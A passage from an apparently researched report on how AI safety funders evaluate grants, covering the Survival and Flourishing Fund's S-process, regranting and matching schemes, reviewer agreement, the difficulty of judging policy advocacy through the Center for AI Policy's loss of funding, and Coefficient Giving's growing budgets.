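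The funder's curves matter as much as the Recommenders'. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million, but the track directed $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six people on the Main Track did. The whole round had an estimated budget of $10–20 million and ended at over $34 million, and several earlier rounds also exceeded their estimates. Perhaps Tallinn gives more once somebody has shown him what the money would buy, in which case the evaluators were increasing the amount he gave as well as dividing it.

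Other donors can also use the curves to see where additional money would go. In the example, Ben would direct another $100,000 to the course. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports the same calculation for an additional $5 million and $15 million. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would have received $780,000 of the first $5 million. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 of the $5 million, but $1.21 million of the $15 million. These estimates took no further investigation, though beyond $5 million they go past the range Tallinn's own curves covered.

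### What temporary evaluators cost

The fund asks each Recommender for about 30 hours. At that rate, twelve Recommenders would have had a combined three hours for each of the roughly 120 proposals in 2025, and would have directed about $95,000 per hour. The same total would allow 1.8 hours for each of the roughly 200 proposals in 2026.

In practice the work takes longer. *SFF is very suboptimal*, an essay by one of the 2026 Recommenders, describes a request to glance at 150 to 200 applications in one hour, about 20 seconds each, and score them from 0 to 4. Its author also complained of faulty software and of colleagues with little grantmaking experience. The head of the company that runs the process replied that Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and could divide the deeper investigations among themselves.

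Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who has served four times, reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he spent more than 30 hours each time, and sometimes several times that. He already knew many of the applicants and still felt "starved for time". He was positive about the process overall, and would have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than the round had.

Some of the time saving came from AI. *SFF is very suboptimal* suggests that Recommenders read no application in full, and says they often worked from AI summaries instead. Mowshowitz found that the new AI tools helped a lot. Both reports are impressions, and neither measures how accurate the summaries were. A summary can leave out a detail that would have changed a reader's mind, and a reader who never opens the application won't know. The essay favors shorter applications that people actually read.

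The curves can also misrepresent what people think. One experienced Recommender's curves initially implied that no applicant could do anything useful with more than $1.7 million, and the Recommender changed some of them after the essay's author objected. Applicants also have a reason to exaggerate how much they could use. If the first dollar is worth 10 and the value falls linearly to zero at $200,000, the dollar after the first $100,000 is worth 5. If the applicant persuades a Recommender that it could use $400,000, that dollar's value on the curve rises to 7.5.

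The main 2026 round closed to applications on 22 April and planned to announce its recommendations in September. Speculation Grants partly make up for this five-month delay, and Speculators approved over $8 million of them in April and May. In 2025, their quick decisions mostly agreed with the full round's slower ones. Organisations that the full round recommended had already received about $6.7 million in Speculation Grants, and only $0.59 million of that exceeded the final recommendations. The Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000, but the round recommended $383,000. This comparison overstates the agreement because it leaves out any organisation that received an early grant and then no recommendation.

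Other weaknesses follow from using temporary staff. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* points out that nobody is responsible for following a grantee from year to year, and that a Recommender who may be gone next year has little influence over what a grantee does. A reply noted that three to six Recommenders usually return and that the Speculators and paid staff provide some continuity. Temporary evaluators still can't easily do active grantmaking. Someone trying to do it in a biological field commented that each grant took at least days and more often weeks or months, and that the effort was easy to waste without a firm budget.

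Oliver Habryka, who helped build the software, defends the competition between evaluators on the grounds that foundation staff share a reputation and so have a reason to hide their disagreements from the donor, while S-process evaluators criticise one another in front of him. But S-process evaluators also have a reason to tell the donor what he wants to hear. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how closely the donor reads the arguments.

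### Faster rounds

Lightspeed Grants, which Habryka launched in 2023, used much the same method but aimed to decide within 60 days. Speculators could use their existing budgets to fund applicants who needed money sooner. Habryka's *Launching Lightspeed Grants* calls these venture grants. The programme granted $9.62 million, which was nearly twice what it had planned and about 6% of what applicants had requested.

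Lightspeed ran at the same time as a Survival and Flourishing Fund round, with the same main donor but different Recommenders. Two panels assessed many of the same organisations, which gave applicants a second chance but took up a lot of scarce grantmakers' time.

Habryka returned to the idea in 2026 with *Lightcone Commons*, a platform open to any donor giving at least $100,000 a year. Rounds were planned for every three months, with recommendations due two months after each deadline, and the first was expected to distribute $15–25 million. The application has four required sections. Evaluators may ignore any proposal outside their field, which removes the task that had overwhelmed the 2026 Recommenders.

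Habryka estimates that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator could finish the process in two or three hours. Choosing among unfamiliar evaluators would take about 10 hours, and judging the applications directly would take about 50. When several donors want to fund the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets, so none of them gains by waiting for the others to pay. For example, if a donor with $3 million and another with $1 million both want to give a project $100,000, the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000.

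Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. On $20 million, that is $400,000 for evaluators and $600,000 for the platform. Paying evaluators should attract more of them. But an evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether it goes to one organisation or to 50 individuals, and the 50 small grants take much more work. The fee therefore encourages evaluators to favour large grants, although Habryka writes that many of the most effective grants are small.

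### Regranting after the Future Fund

Regranting continued after the Future Fund closed. Manifund, a funding website, runs a programme in which AI safety regrantors mostly back individuals and new projects, much as angel investors back early-stage companies. Donors can support the programme as a whole, and those who give more than about $50,000 a year can sponsor a regrantor who shares their interests.

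Regranting takes little of the donor's time, because the donor chooses a person instead of dozens of projects, but its success depends heavily on choosing that person well. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* describes the quality of one group of regrantors as extremely variable and suggests that some of the best made few grants. Many of the Future Fund's regrantors were also inactive.

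The Survival and Flourishing Fund learns which of its Speculators choose well by restoring money to their budgets when a later round endorses the projects they funded. If a Speculator gives $10,000 to a new group and the next round recommends $50,000 for it, the group receives the other $40,000 and the Speculator has $10,000 to use again. Speculators whose choices the Recommenders reject run out of money. Speculators get this feedback within months, long before anyone can tell whether a project has succeeded. But the system rewards them for predicting what the Recommenders will like, so they have a reason to pass over any kind of project the Recommenders overlook.

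### Matching other donors

A matching offer can save even more work. The two-for-one match for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 required only one decision from Open Philanthropy. The fund's managers judged the applications, and the amount other donors gave determined how much Open Philanthropy would pay.

A donor who gave $1 caused the fund to receive $3, but that didn't make the gift three times as valuable. Let *v* be the good that a dollar does at the fund and *u* the good it would have done if Open Philanthropy had spent it elsewhere. The value of the donor's dollar is then:

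v + 2(v − u) = 3v − 2u

The gift is worth *v*, the same as without a match, if Open Philanthropy's alternative was just as good (*u* equals *v*), and 3*v* if the alternative was worthless. The Long-Term Future Fund gave the same range when it told donors to give elsewhere if they knew of an organisation one to three times as good, depending on their opinion of Open Philanthropy's other spending. The formula holds only if nobody else would have claimed the match. If other donors would have used it up anyway, the gift is worth only *v*.

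The Survival and Flourishing Fund began offering matching pledges to individual applicants in 2025, and these pledges made up about $9.7 million, or 28%, of its recommendations. A $300,000 pledge at three to one pays in full only if the applicant raises $100,000 elsewhere. The fund wanted to bring in more donors and make organisations less dependent on it, so its algorithm favoured applicants who accepted a pledge. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that most Recommenders probably didn't understand how this worked in 2026, because they learned the details only at the very end.

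Matching other donors' gifts reduces the judging a fund has to do only if those donors judge the project themselves. If they give because a respected fund has offered a match, and the fund counts their gifts as evidence that the project is good, nobody has examined it properly.

### Short first applications

Funders can also save time by asking for a shorter application at the start. In its 2025 call for technical safety research, Open Philanthropy invited full proposals only after reading a 300-word expression of interest from each applicant. Reading 300 words takes less than two minutes, so a grantmaker could read 1,000 expressions of interest in about 30 hours.

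UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged applications to its Alignment Project in two stages. The project had £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, asked 101 applicants for full applications, and funded 60 of them. If a full application takes 20 hours to write, the first stage spared the other 700 or so applicants about 14,000 hours of work. Most of the risk of error was also in the first stage, because it eliminated seven in eight applicants, while the second eliminated two in five of the rest.

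Shorter application forms attract more applicants. The company that runs the S-process has kept its long form partly because it fears that an easier one would bring in careless proposals that compete with serious ones for attention. Critics reply that the long form also drives away promising projects. Both effects are plausible, but a long form mainly tests whether applicants have the time and patience to complete it, and a competent reader can judge the idea from a short first-stage application.

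A short application form does not speed up the hard cases. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog Astral Codex Ten's grant programme received 654 applications and made 42 grants. The programme turned down some good ideas because it could not evaluate them deeply enough to be comfortable funding them. Open calls also take up staff time, and Luke Muehlhauser writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that Coefficient Giving closed one to free people to create new organisations.

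### How far reviewers agree

All these methods give each proposal less attention than a traditional investigation would. The harm depends on how much further review would improve the decision, and experiments in mainstream science suggest that even careful reviewers often disagree.

For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent new reviewers 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on. The new scores would have reversed the decision on roughly a quarter of them. About half the proposals had originally received funding, so funding the same number at random would have reversed about half the decisions. The reviewers therefore did much better than chance, but many applicants' outcomes depended on who reviewed them.

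For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier, Markus Brauer and colleagues recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different applications. However, the agency had eventually funded all 25. Ranking good proposals is harder than separating good from bad, so the reviewers might have agreed far more if the set had included hopeless applications.

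If reviewers disagree because they have different tastes, giving one of them more time won't help much, but asking several will. Suppose that two reviewers' scores for the same proposals have a correlation of 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A standard formula gives the correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of *k* reviewers:

panel correlation = 0.2k / (1 + 0.2(k − 1))

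Averaging the scores of four reviewers on each panel raises the correlation between panels to 0.5, compared with 0.2 between individual reviewers. A funder with eight hours to spend on a proposal could get this consistency from four two-hour reviews. One eight-hour review would match it only if the extra time raised the correlation between individual reviewers to 0.5. Consistent scores can still be inaccurate, because reviewers who share a mistaken theory of alignment will agree and be wrong. The S-process avoids averaging most of its scores, on the view that a project one good judge loves may be better than one that everybody mildly likes. This helps unusual ideas get funded, but some projects also get funded because one person overrated them.

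These studies tested how well people score written proposals, which is only part of investigating a grant. A grantmaker with more time can also call one of the applicant's former colleagues, discover that another funder has refused the project, or persuade the applicant to change the plan. Muehlhauser wrote that he knew specific things that made him pessimistic about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees, and wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen them. An extra hour is probably better spent finding such facts than deciding which of two good proposals deserves the higher score.

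## Why AI policy grants are harder to evaluate than technical research grants

The reviewers in those experiments were judging research, where an expert can at least check whether a finding is true. A policy grant is harder to judge because it can succeed by every measure its funder can observe and still have no effect or do harm.

The imaginary group of four researchers wanted $1 million to study whether AI models conceal their reasoning. A second imaginary group, which does advocacy in Washington, wants $1 million for two years to try to persuade Congress to make developers let outside auditors test their most powerful models before release.

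| Stage | Technical grant | Advocacy grant |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Another researcher can say whether the experiments would detect concealed reasoning | Somebody has to judge whether the law would help and whether this Congress might pass it |
| People | Papers, code and former supervisors | A reputation among officials, who speak frankly only to people they trust |
| Progress | Early results, including failed experiments | Meetings, draft text and promises, mostly private |
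| Result | Other groups can repeat the experiments | A bill passes, changes or stalls, and several groups claim credit |
| Renewal | A method that keeps failing is a reason to stop | An excellent group would probably also have no law to show after two years |

Most of the difficulty in evaluating AI policy grants comes from advocacy. Policy research is easier to evaluate than advocacy but harder than technical research. An expert can criticise a study of how AI audits would work much as another researcher can criticise an experiment.

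### Whether the goal is good

A funder may not know whether a policy grant would do good or harm if it succeeded. For example, if an advocacy group secures outside audits of AI models, the audits might catch a dangerous model before release, but they might also push AI development towards countries with lower safety standards. Luke Muehlhauser called this kind of doubt "sign uncertainty" in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). His examples included tighter regulation in America and Europe, and faster AI development, which might ease political conflict by speeding up economic growth or might leave too little time to prepare.

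He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. On average it produces 40 units, or one for every $25,000. A second $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. It produces 20 units on average, or one for every $50,000. A funder willing to pay at most $25,000 per unit would refuse the second grant, even though it is twice as likely to do good as harm.

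Vetting is also worth more for the second grant. If an investigator could learn the outcome in advance, the funder would refuse either grant 60% of the time and save $600,000 on average. With the second grant, it would also avoid an average of 20 units of harm, which would cost $500,000 to offset at $25,000 per unit. Foresight is therefore worth nearly twice as much when a grant could do either good or harm, but investigators are least likely to have it in those cases.

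Muehlhauser had met this problem in grants for technical alignment work too, but more often in governance. Open Philanthropy responded by funding training, advice to governments, and research into which goals were worth pursuing. Most of the 37 grants it listed went to universities, think tanks and research institutes, and it had not settled on policies it wanted anyone to promote. A funder can therefore prefer research to advocacy because it doesn't know what to advocate. That reason should weaken as the research produces answers, and by 2025 some advocates thought the research had produced enough.

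### Who deserves the credit

Muehlhauser took encouragement from the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, which paid for securing and dismantling nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a study of the danger, and Ash Carter, a co-author, presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said that it had an "astounding effect" and that the senators built a consensus within about a month. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

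Few grants can be linked to a law as clearly as this one. But by Carter's own account, which Open Philanthropy quotes in a note, the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar plan when he briefed them. The study may have improved the law or sped its passage, or Congress may have passed much the same law without it.

Credit becomes even harder to divide when more groups are involved. Suppose five groups supported a bill that passed. If the bill needed the work of all five, each group can truthfully say that it would have failed without their work. If any four would have been enough, no group can truthfully say this. A funder who adds up its grantees' claims could therefore count the same law five times or not at all.

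In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued that policy advocacy in general is hard to evaluate. They compared two well-funded American campaigns that had similar strategies. One ended in the health care reform of 2010, while the other, for a limit on carbon emissions with tradable permits, produced a bill that never reached the Senate floor. They thought the difference might have been mainly luck, so a funder who copied the winning campaign's tactics might have learned nothing useful.

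### Long waits, private wins and opponents

Advocacy usually fails, because Congress takes up few subjects and passes few laws. A cause can also make no progress for decades and then advance suddenly. Teles and Schmitt give the example of the ban on openly gay people serving in the US military, which Congress repealed in 2010 after years of litigation and quiet persuasion. A funder who had stopped paying in 2005 for lack of progress would have made a mistake.

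A funder can learn more about a group's ability from one failed technical grant than from a decade of failed advocacy grants, as an example with invented percentages shows. Suppose a strong advocacy group has a 10% chance of getting its law passed during a two-year grant and a weak group has a 5% chance. A funder who initially thinks a group is equally likely to be strong or weak should lower the chance that it is strong from 50% to only 49% after one grant without a law, and to 43% after five such grants over ten years. Now suppose a strong technical group has a 60% chance of producing a useful result in two years and a weak one has a 20% chance. After one grant without a result, the funder should lower the chance that the group is strong from 50% to 33%.

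Funders often ask for interim goals, such as a number of co-sponsors for a bill or a smaller law in one state, but these can be misleading. According to Teles and Schmitt, a modest law may persuade politicians that they have dealt with the problem, and an early win may alert the opposition.

It is even harder to tell whether a grant prevented a loss. Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions during what it considered a brief political opportunity. If those institutions survive, nobody will know whether they were in danger or whether the polling helped.

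Many policy successes are private. A legislator's office that accepts an outsider's wording for a bill usually doesn't want that known, and an advocate who publicizes it may not be consulted again. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser argued that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies. A funder can verify a private success only if it knows someone who was present and will talk about it.

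Advocates also face opponents who learn from them. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that an issue had mass support, but it became much less persuasive when everyone did it. In AI, the opponents also have much more money. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, about 15 times the yearly budget of the Center for AI Policy, a small advocacy group. That group's director, Jason Green-Lowe, counted 299 corporate lobbyists and thought there was essentially no chance that all of them would overlook a bill for months. A tactic that worked before opponents noticed it may not work again, so a good track record predicts less in advocacy than in research.

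### Judging the advocate

Teles and Schmitt concluded that funders should mostly evaluate organisations rather than the individual campaigns they run. A good organisation notices when politics shifts, understands its opponents, and changes its plans in time. A detailed strategy document is weak evidence of these abilities, since it only describes what the group will do if events go as expected.

To evaluate a policy grant, a grantmaker has to stay close to the politics. Staff at many conservative foundations spent much of their time reading what their grantees wrote instead of asking them for quantitative reports. Grantmakers can also ask people in the same policy network whom they listen to. Competitors may be too harsh, friends may be too kind, and advocates overstate their own importance, so the answers are useful only to someone who knows how to discount them. Teles and Schmitt compare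 this person to an intelligence analyst who pieces together a picture from unreliable sources. Because building the necessary trust can take years, they want funders to keep such staff for a long time.

They also recommend placing many different bets and judging the whole portfolio over a long period. This helps less than it seems. With the chances used above, 20 grants would produce an average of two new laws if the groups were strong and one if they were weak. But the strong portfolio would produce at most one law about 39% of the time, and the weak one would produce at least two about 26% of the time. Real results would vary even more, because all 20 groups would be facing the same Congress.

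If policy results are too rare and ambiguous to show which advocates are good, they also can't show which evaluators are good at recognising them. A grantmaker could therefore gain years of contacts and confidence without getting better at judging advocates.

Others in the field thought Teles and Schmitt had given up too much. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review drew on experience to support more rigorous evaluation. In a response in the same publication, Lisa Ranghelli, who directed a project at the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, described how evaluators could check an advocate's role with policymakers, peers and the media. She agreed that no single measure was enough. Such checks are useful for exposing false claims of credit, but they can't show whether a law would have passed anyway.

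### Lobbying law and donors' own limits

American tax law adds a difficulty that rarely affects technical grants. A 501(c)(3) organisation, the ordinary kind of charity, can receive tax-deductible donations but may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby for its social purpose without a fixed limit, but its donors can't deduct their gifts. The law defines lobbying as supporting or opposing particular legislation, so balanced research on a policy question usually doesn't count.

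Most charities can choose to have their lobbying spending limited by a fixed scale. They may spend up to 20% of their first $500,000 of yearly charitable spending on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, with a total maximum of $1 million. They may use no more than a quarter of this allowance to urge the public to contact legislators.

The Center for AI Policy needed about $1.6 million a year. A charity of that size could spend $230,000 on lobbying:

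$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $5,000 = $230,000

Green-Lowe estimated that a charity could have done about 40% of the work of the group, a 501(c)(4). The other 60% would have cost roughly $960,000, over four times a charity's lobbying allowance.

Private foundations face stricter rules. They pay a heavy tax on any money they earmark for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that lobbies within its own limits. Donor-advised funds, which are accounts for setting aside money for charity, generally can't support 501(c)(4) work. Individual donors can give to a 501(c)(4), but they can't deduct the gift. If a deduction saves 35 cents of tax per dollar, a $1 million gift to a charity costs the donor $650,000, while the same gift to a 501(c)(4) costs the full $1 million and has to do about 1.5 times as much good to be an equally good use of the donor's money.

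A grantmaker has to find out how much of a plan is lobbying and which donors can legally fund it. An advocacy group can fail to raise money even if everyone who evaluated it liked it.

Politics also affects which policy grants a donor will make. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He denied that this caused a shortage of money, because other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for such work. His team had searched for years and found few opportunities good enough to recommend. A critic replied that the team had little contact with the people who could do the work. Both could be right, since a grantmaker who knows few conservatives can't easily tell whether good conservative groups are scarce or it just hasn't met them.

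### The Center for AI Policy loses its funding

The Center for AI Policy, which ran out of money in 2025, is an example of these difficulties. It launched in June 2023 to lobby Congress for strong AI safety laws. By the start of 2025, it had ten staff, including lobbyists with long experience in Washington. It had drafted a model bill that would require private audits of the most powerful AI systems and let a government office block unsafe releases.

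In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy had about $150,000 left, roughly a month's expenses. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and others had turned it down. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, appealed to the public and wrote a series of posts arguing that the field funded too much research and too little advocacy. The group had suspended operations by the time the series ended in June.

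He estimated that the field employed three governance researchers for every advocate, even though plenty of good ideas still needed someone to draft them in detail and present them to Congress. He argued that this happened because the grantmakers were mostly researchers themselves, and that they had no formal procedure that might have corrected a preference for familiar work.

For the second step, he went through the public profiles of staff at five funders. He counted one person with definite experience of political advocacy, five borderline cases, and ten people with a little experience. He weighted these groups at 100%, 50% and 15%, which gave the equivalent of five advocacy experts. A similar method gave 19 researchers, almost four for every advocate.

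Researchers outnumbered advocates by between 2.2 to 1 and 8.6 to 1, depending on how the five borderline cases are classified. But Green-Lowe left out time spent researching policy at think tanks, even in Washington, so his count shows a lack of campaigning experience more than a lack of policy knowledge.

The grantmakers' backgrounds may not have caused their choices. The tax rules and uncertainty about policy goals would both have favoured research whoever was in charge. And a funder that hires from a field made up mostly of researchers will end up with researchers too.

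Green-Lowe learned more telling details about individual decisions. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had previously supported the group, admitted not being a Washington insider and relying mainly on what people there said. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager said he didn't know enough about the group to have a strong view. Another worried that the group blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might wipe out humanity. This suggests that some evaluators were in a poor position to make these decisions, though it doesn't show that the decisions were wrong.

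### Scores for advocates

For five years Green-Lowe had helped run competitions for grants to homeless services, where written rubrics (lists of criteria with points attached) decided most of the score. One programme could earn up to eight points for providing the apartments it had promised and three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Applicants could see in advance how the judges would score them. He wanted AI safety funders to use rubrics in the same way, but to be free to overrule the total if they explained why.

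His claim that funders had no formal criteria was too broad. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risk. The call they applied to closed in January 2026, according to the Longterm Wiki. The Long-Term Future Fund gave every application a numerical score. Neither funder published weights for its criteria or told him how his group had scored on each one.

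He suggested several measures for advocacy in Congress. The table compares them with the group's own figures for its two years of work.

| Proposed measure | Center for AI Policy's figure | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings with politicians and their staff | 406 | Junior staff will meet almost anyone |
| Events that attract them | 8 briefings in Congress, with more than 150 staff attending | People may come without agreeing |
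| Favourable mentions in major media | 46 appearances, not sorted by tone | Coverage may follow the news, whatever the group does |
| Endorsements quoted in congressional press releases | 3 offices | Sponsors like to list supporters |
| Edits to bills, weighted by importance | 3 offices accepted edits | No edited bill passed, and the group could not name the offices |

For work on the executive branch or the courts, he proposed counting edits to regulations or citations in judges' opinions.

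The figures that are easiest to collect are the least informative. A funder can count meetings from a calendar, but a change to a bill is much closer to the grant's purpose, and only someone with contacts in the relevant office can confirm it. Teles and Schmitt would agree with Green-Lowe that funders need people who understand politics. But they would probably expect those people to still have to use their judgement, and his rubric to make the results look precise.

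One grantmaker objected that advocates would pursue the score, perhaps by scheduling hundreds of useless meetings. Green-Lowe answered that a funder could also score the quality of meetings, and that cheating is rarely worth the trouble when the rubric is detailed. The comparison with homeless shelters seems weak here, because an inspector can check whether a bed is occupied more easily than whether a meeting was useful. Still, even a rubric with rough scores would let grantees know what a funder expects. If a funder had written down in 2023 what it expected for $2 million, Green-Lowe could have aimed for that or declined the money.

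### What funders and commenters replied

Green-Lowe had a stake in the question, since his organisation had lost its funding and he concluded that groups like his deserved more money. He had also benefited from informal judgements before they went against him. In 2024, several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call.

The funders' answers were short. Open Philanthropy praised the policy thinking of Green-Lowe's group but doubted its political skill and its lobbying record. It said its bar for 501(c)(4) groups was especially high, partly because of the tax rules, and that several good advocacy groups were competing for too little money. Longview Philanthropy also said it had found more promising policy work than its donors could fund. Green-Lowe sent all five funders drafts of his criticism of their staffing and methods before publishing it. Several corrected mistakes,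 but he thought none had answered his main points.

Open Philanthropy's reply followed the approach that Teles and Schmitt recommend, because it judged the advocates rather than the progress of a particular bill. The drawback is that Green-Lowe could hardly dispute a general impression of his political skill the way he could have disputed an incorrect count of meetings.

One commenter warned donors about adverse selection, since the major funders had all refused the group. The group might have offended officials, taken up time that better advocates needed, or proposed unrealistic laws. Green-Lowe called these good criteria and said he would probably have accepted the decision if a funder had given him such a specific reason. He suspected that funders had given too much weight to a co-founder's departure, which he said had mostly private causes. He also said he would gladly have taken doubtful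 donors to meetings.

A former employee gave a more critical account later that year. He said the group had hired too quickly, put people in unsuitable roles and lacked technical expertise, and that two founding members had left early because of disagreements about its direction. After talking to people who knew the funders, he came to think these mistakes mattered more than he had first believed, though he still thought the bar for advocacy was too high. He had reasons to defend his old employer, so his criticisms should be taken seriously.

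Some donors sided with Green-Lowe. One had compared AI policy groups in *Where I am donating in 2024* (2024) and preferred policy work to alignment research. In 2025, the donor gave Green-Lowe's group $10,000 and guessed that the large funders were too nervous about politics, but acknowledged that they might know something outsiders didn't.

One group's rejection doesn't settle whether funders are biased against advocacy, because they had supported some of its competitors. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed several advocacy groups. It is also unclear how much money advocacy receives. The former employee was 90% confident that direct advocacy got between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding, a range that is wide largely because funders don't publish all their grants.

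### Technical research is hard to judge too

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because a technical grantmaker can learn whether an experiment worked but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely. A study of concealed reasoning may be correct and widely cited but useless by the time powerful systems exist. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested comparing all projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement, for research as well as advocacy.

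Funders often cite later support from other funders as evidence that a technical grant succeeded. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Jesse Richardson of Manifund gives the example of Timaeus, an AI safety organisation that Manifund's regrantors supported before larger funders did. The early funding probably helped Timaeus start sooner. But the later grants mainly show that other grantmakers liked the work, and a policy advocate in Washington could also point to support from other funders.

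It can also be hard to tell whether technical work will do more good than harm. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, which may speed up the AI race that worries safety researchers. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, has said that evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds often debate whether a project's effects would be good or bad. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI counted as both technical and governance work, so it isn't a clear example of either.

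The complaint about staff also extends to technical grants. After several calls with Coefficient Giving's staff, one critic argued that most of its grantmakers lacked a strong understanding of the hardest parts of alignment and therefore overlooked the projects that researchers who had one would choose.

Policy grants would remain somewhat harder to evaluate however good the staff were. Nobody can repeat a session of Congress with one advocacy group removed, and grantmakers will always learn slowly from rare successes. Companies will keep responding to campaigns against them, and tax rules will still restrict who can pay.

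Funders could do more about the other difficulties. An experienced lobbyist can often tell whether a proposal is realistic, whether a group has offended the offices it needs, and whether the group actually changed a bill. Funders already had people with comparable knowledge of technical research. According to *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, the Long-Term Future Fund's part-time grantmakers usually included people working in AI safety. If the grantmakers had included as many working lobbyists, the managers Green-Lowe approached might have known more about his group.

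Muehlhauser disagreed that grantmakers always need such experience. He said that people straight out of university often suited general grantmaking jobs, although specialist and senior roles usually required several years of earlier work. Four such graduates on his team had directed large sums and helped to shape its strategy within 18 months. His view seems reasonable for much policy research, but directing a lot of money is not evidence of choosing grants well. A recent graduate also can't have the long-standing contacts that Teles and Schmitt consider essential, and has to rely on somebody else's.

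Funders have since recruited people with political experience. Open Philanthropy hired Melanie Harris, whom Green-Lowe considered a genuine political expert, in April 2025, shortly after turning down his group. In June, Longview Philanthropy advertised for a specialist in American AI policy, though it would consider people whose experience was in research. By 2026 Coefficient Giving had hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington. These hires make it easier to check an advocate's reputation and private claims. But people with political careers bring their own friends, rivals and favourite tactics, so a funder that relies on one or two of them may adopt their blind spots.

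## 2025 and 2026: a billion dollars a year and too few grantmakers

The new policy staff joined a funder whose budget was growing much faster than its workforce. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

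Six months earlier, in Coefficient Giving's March letter, chief executive Berger had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because some teams would be starting organisations that could not use large sums until 2027 or 2028. August was also an unusual month. If the year ends at exactly $1 billion, the other eleven months will average about $59 million, a sixth of the August figure.

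### What the totals include

Coefficient Giving (2026), in a spring recruiting post, and its staff member Muehlhauser, in a May appeal for grantmakers, both forecast about $1 billion in grants for 2026, but they counted different sets of grants. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, gives a figure for 2025 that Coefficient shared privately with the guide's writer.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
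|---|---|---|
| $46 million in 2024, $157 million in 2025 | Technical AI safety | Coefficient Giving, March 2026 |
| About $1 billion in 2026 | AI safety and catastrophic biological risks | Coefficient Giving, spring 2026 |
| About $1 billion in 2026 | AI grants from Good Ventures, with more from other donors | Muehlhauser, May 2026 |
| Over $400 million in 2025 | AI safety, with no further definition | 80,000 Hours, August 2026 |
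| $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | Coefficient Giving, September 2026 |

The September totals leave out biosecurity, which received $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026. It is less clear whether they include policy work. Coefficient's description doesn't mention it, but the same announcement highlights a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team, was one of the two people who recommended that grant.

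The 80,000 Hours figure for 2025 is at least $49 million higher than the September total of $351 million. Policy grants could explain the gap if the September totals exclude them, but that year's biosecurity grants could explain it just as well, since adding them brings the total to $416 million. These totals therefore can't show how much money went to policy.

Mixing figures from different sources also exaggerates the growth. McAleese counted $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy in 2024, less than 40% of what Coefficient now reports for that year. Comparing his figure with $1 billion makes giving appear to have grown sixteenfold in two years, but by Coefficient's own figures it grew sixfold.

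The totals are also commitments, and grantees will receive some of the money in later years. Epoch's grant, for example, covers three years. According to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), Berger told an interviewer in September that he expected Coefficient to give away $2 billion in 2026, with roughly half going to charities that GiveWell recommends. The other half is too small to cover the more than $1 billion for AI, $150 million for biosecurity and everything else Coefficient supports. He was probably either rounding heavily or counting something narrower than commitments.

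### Thirty to sixty people

Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient's governance team, estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He had spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His estimate rose to between 70 and 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs.

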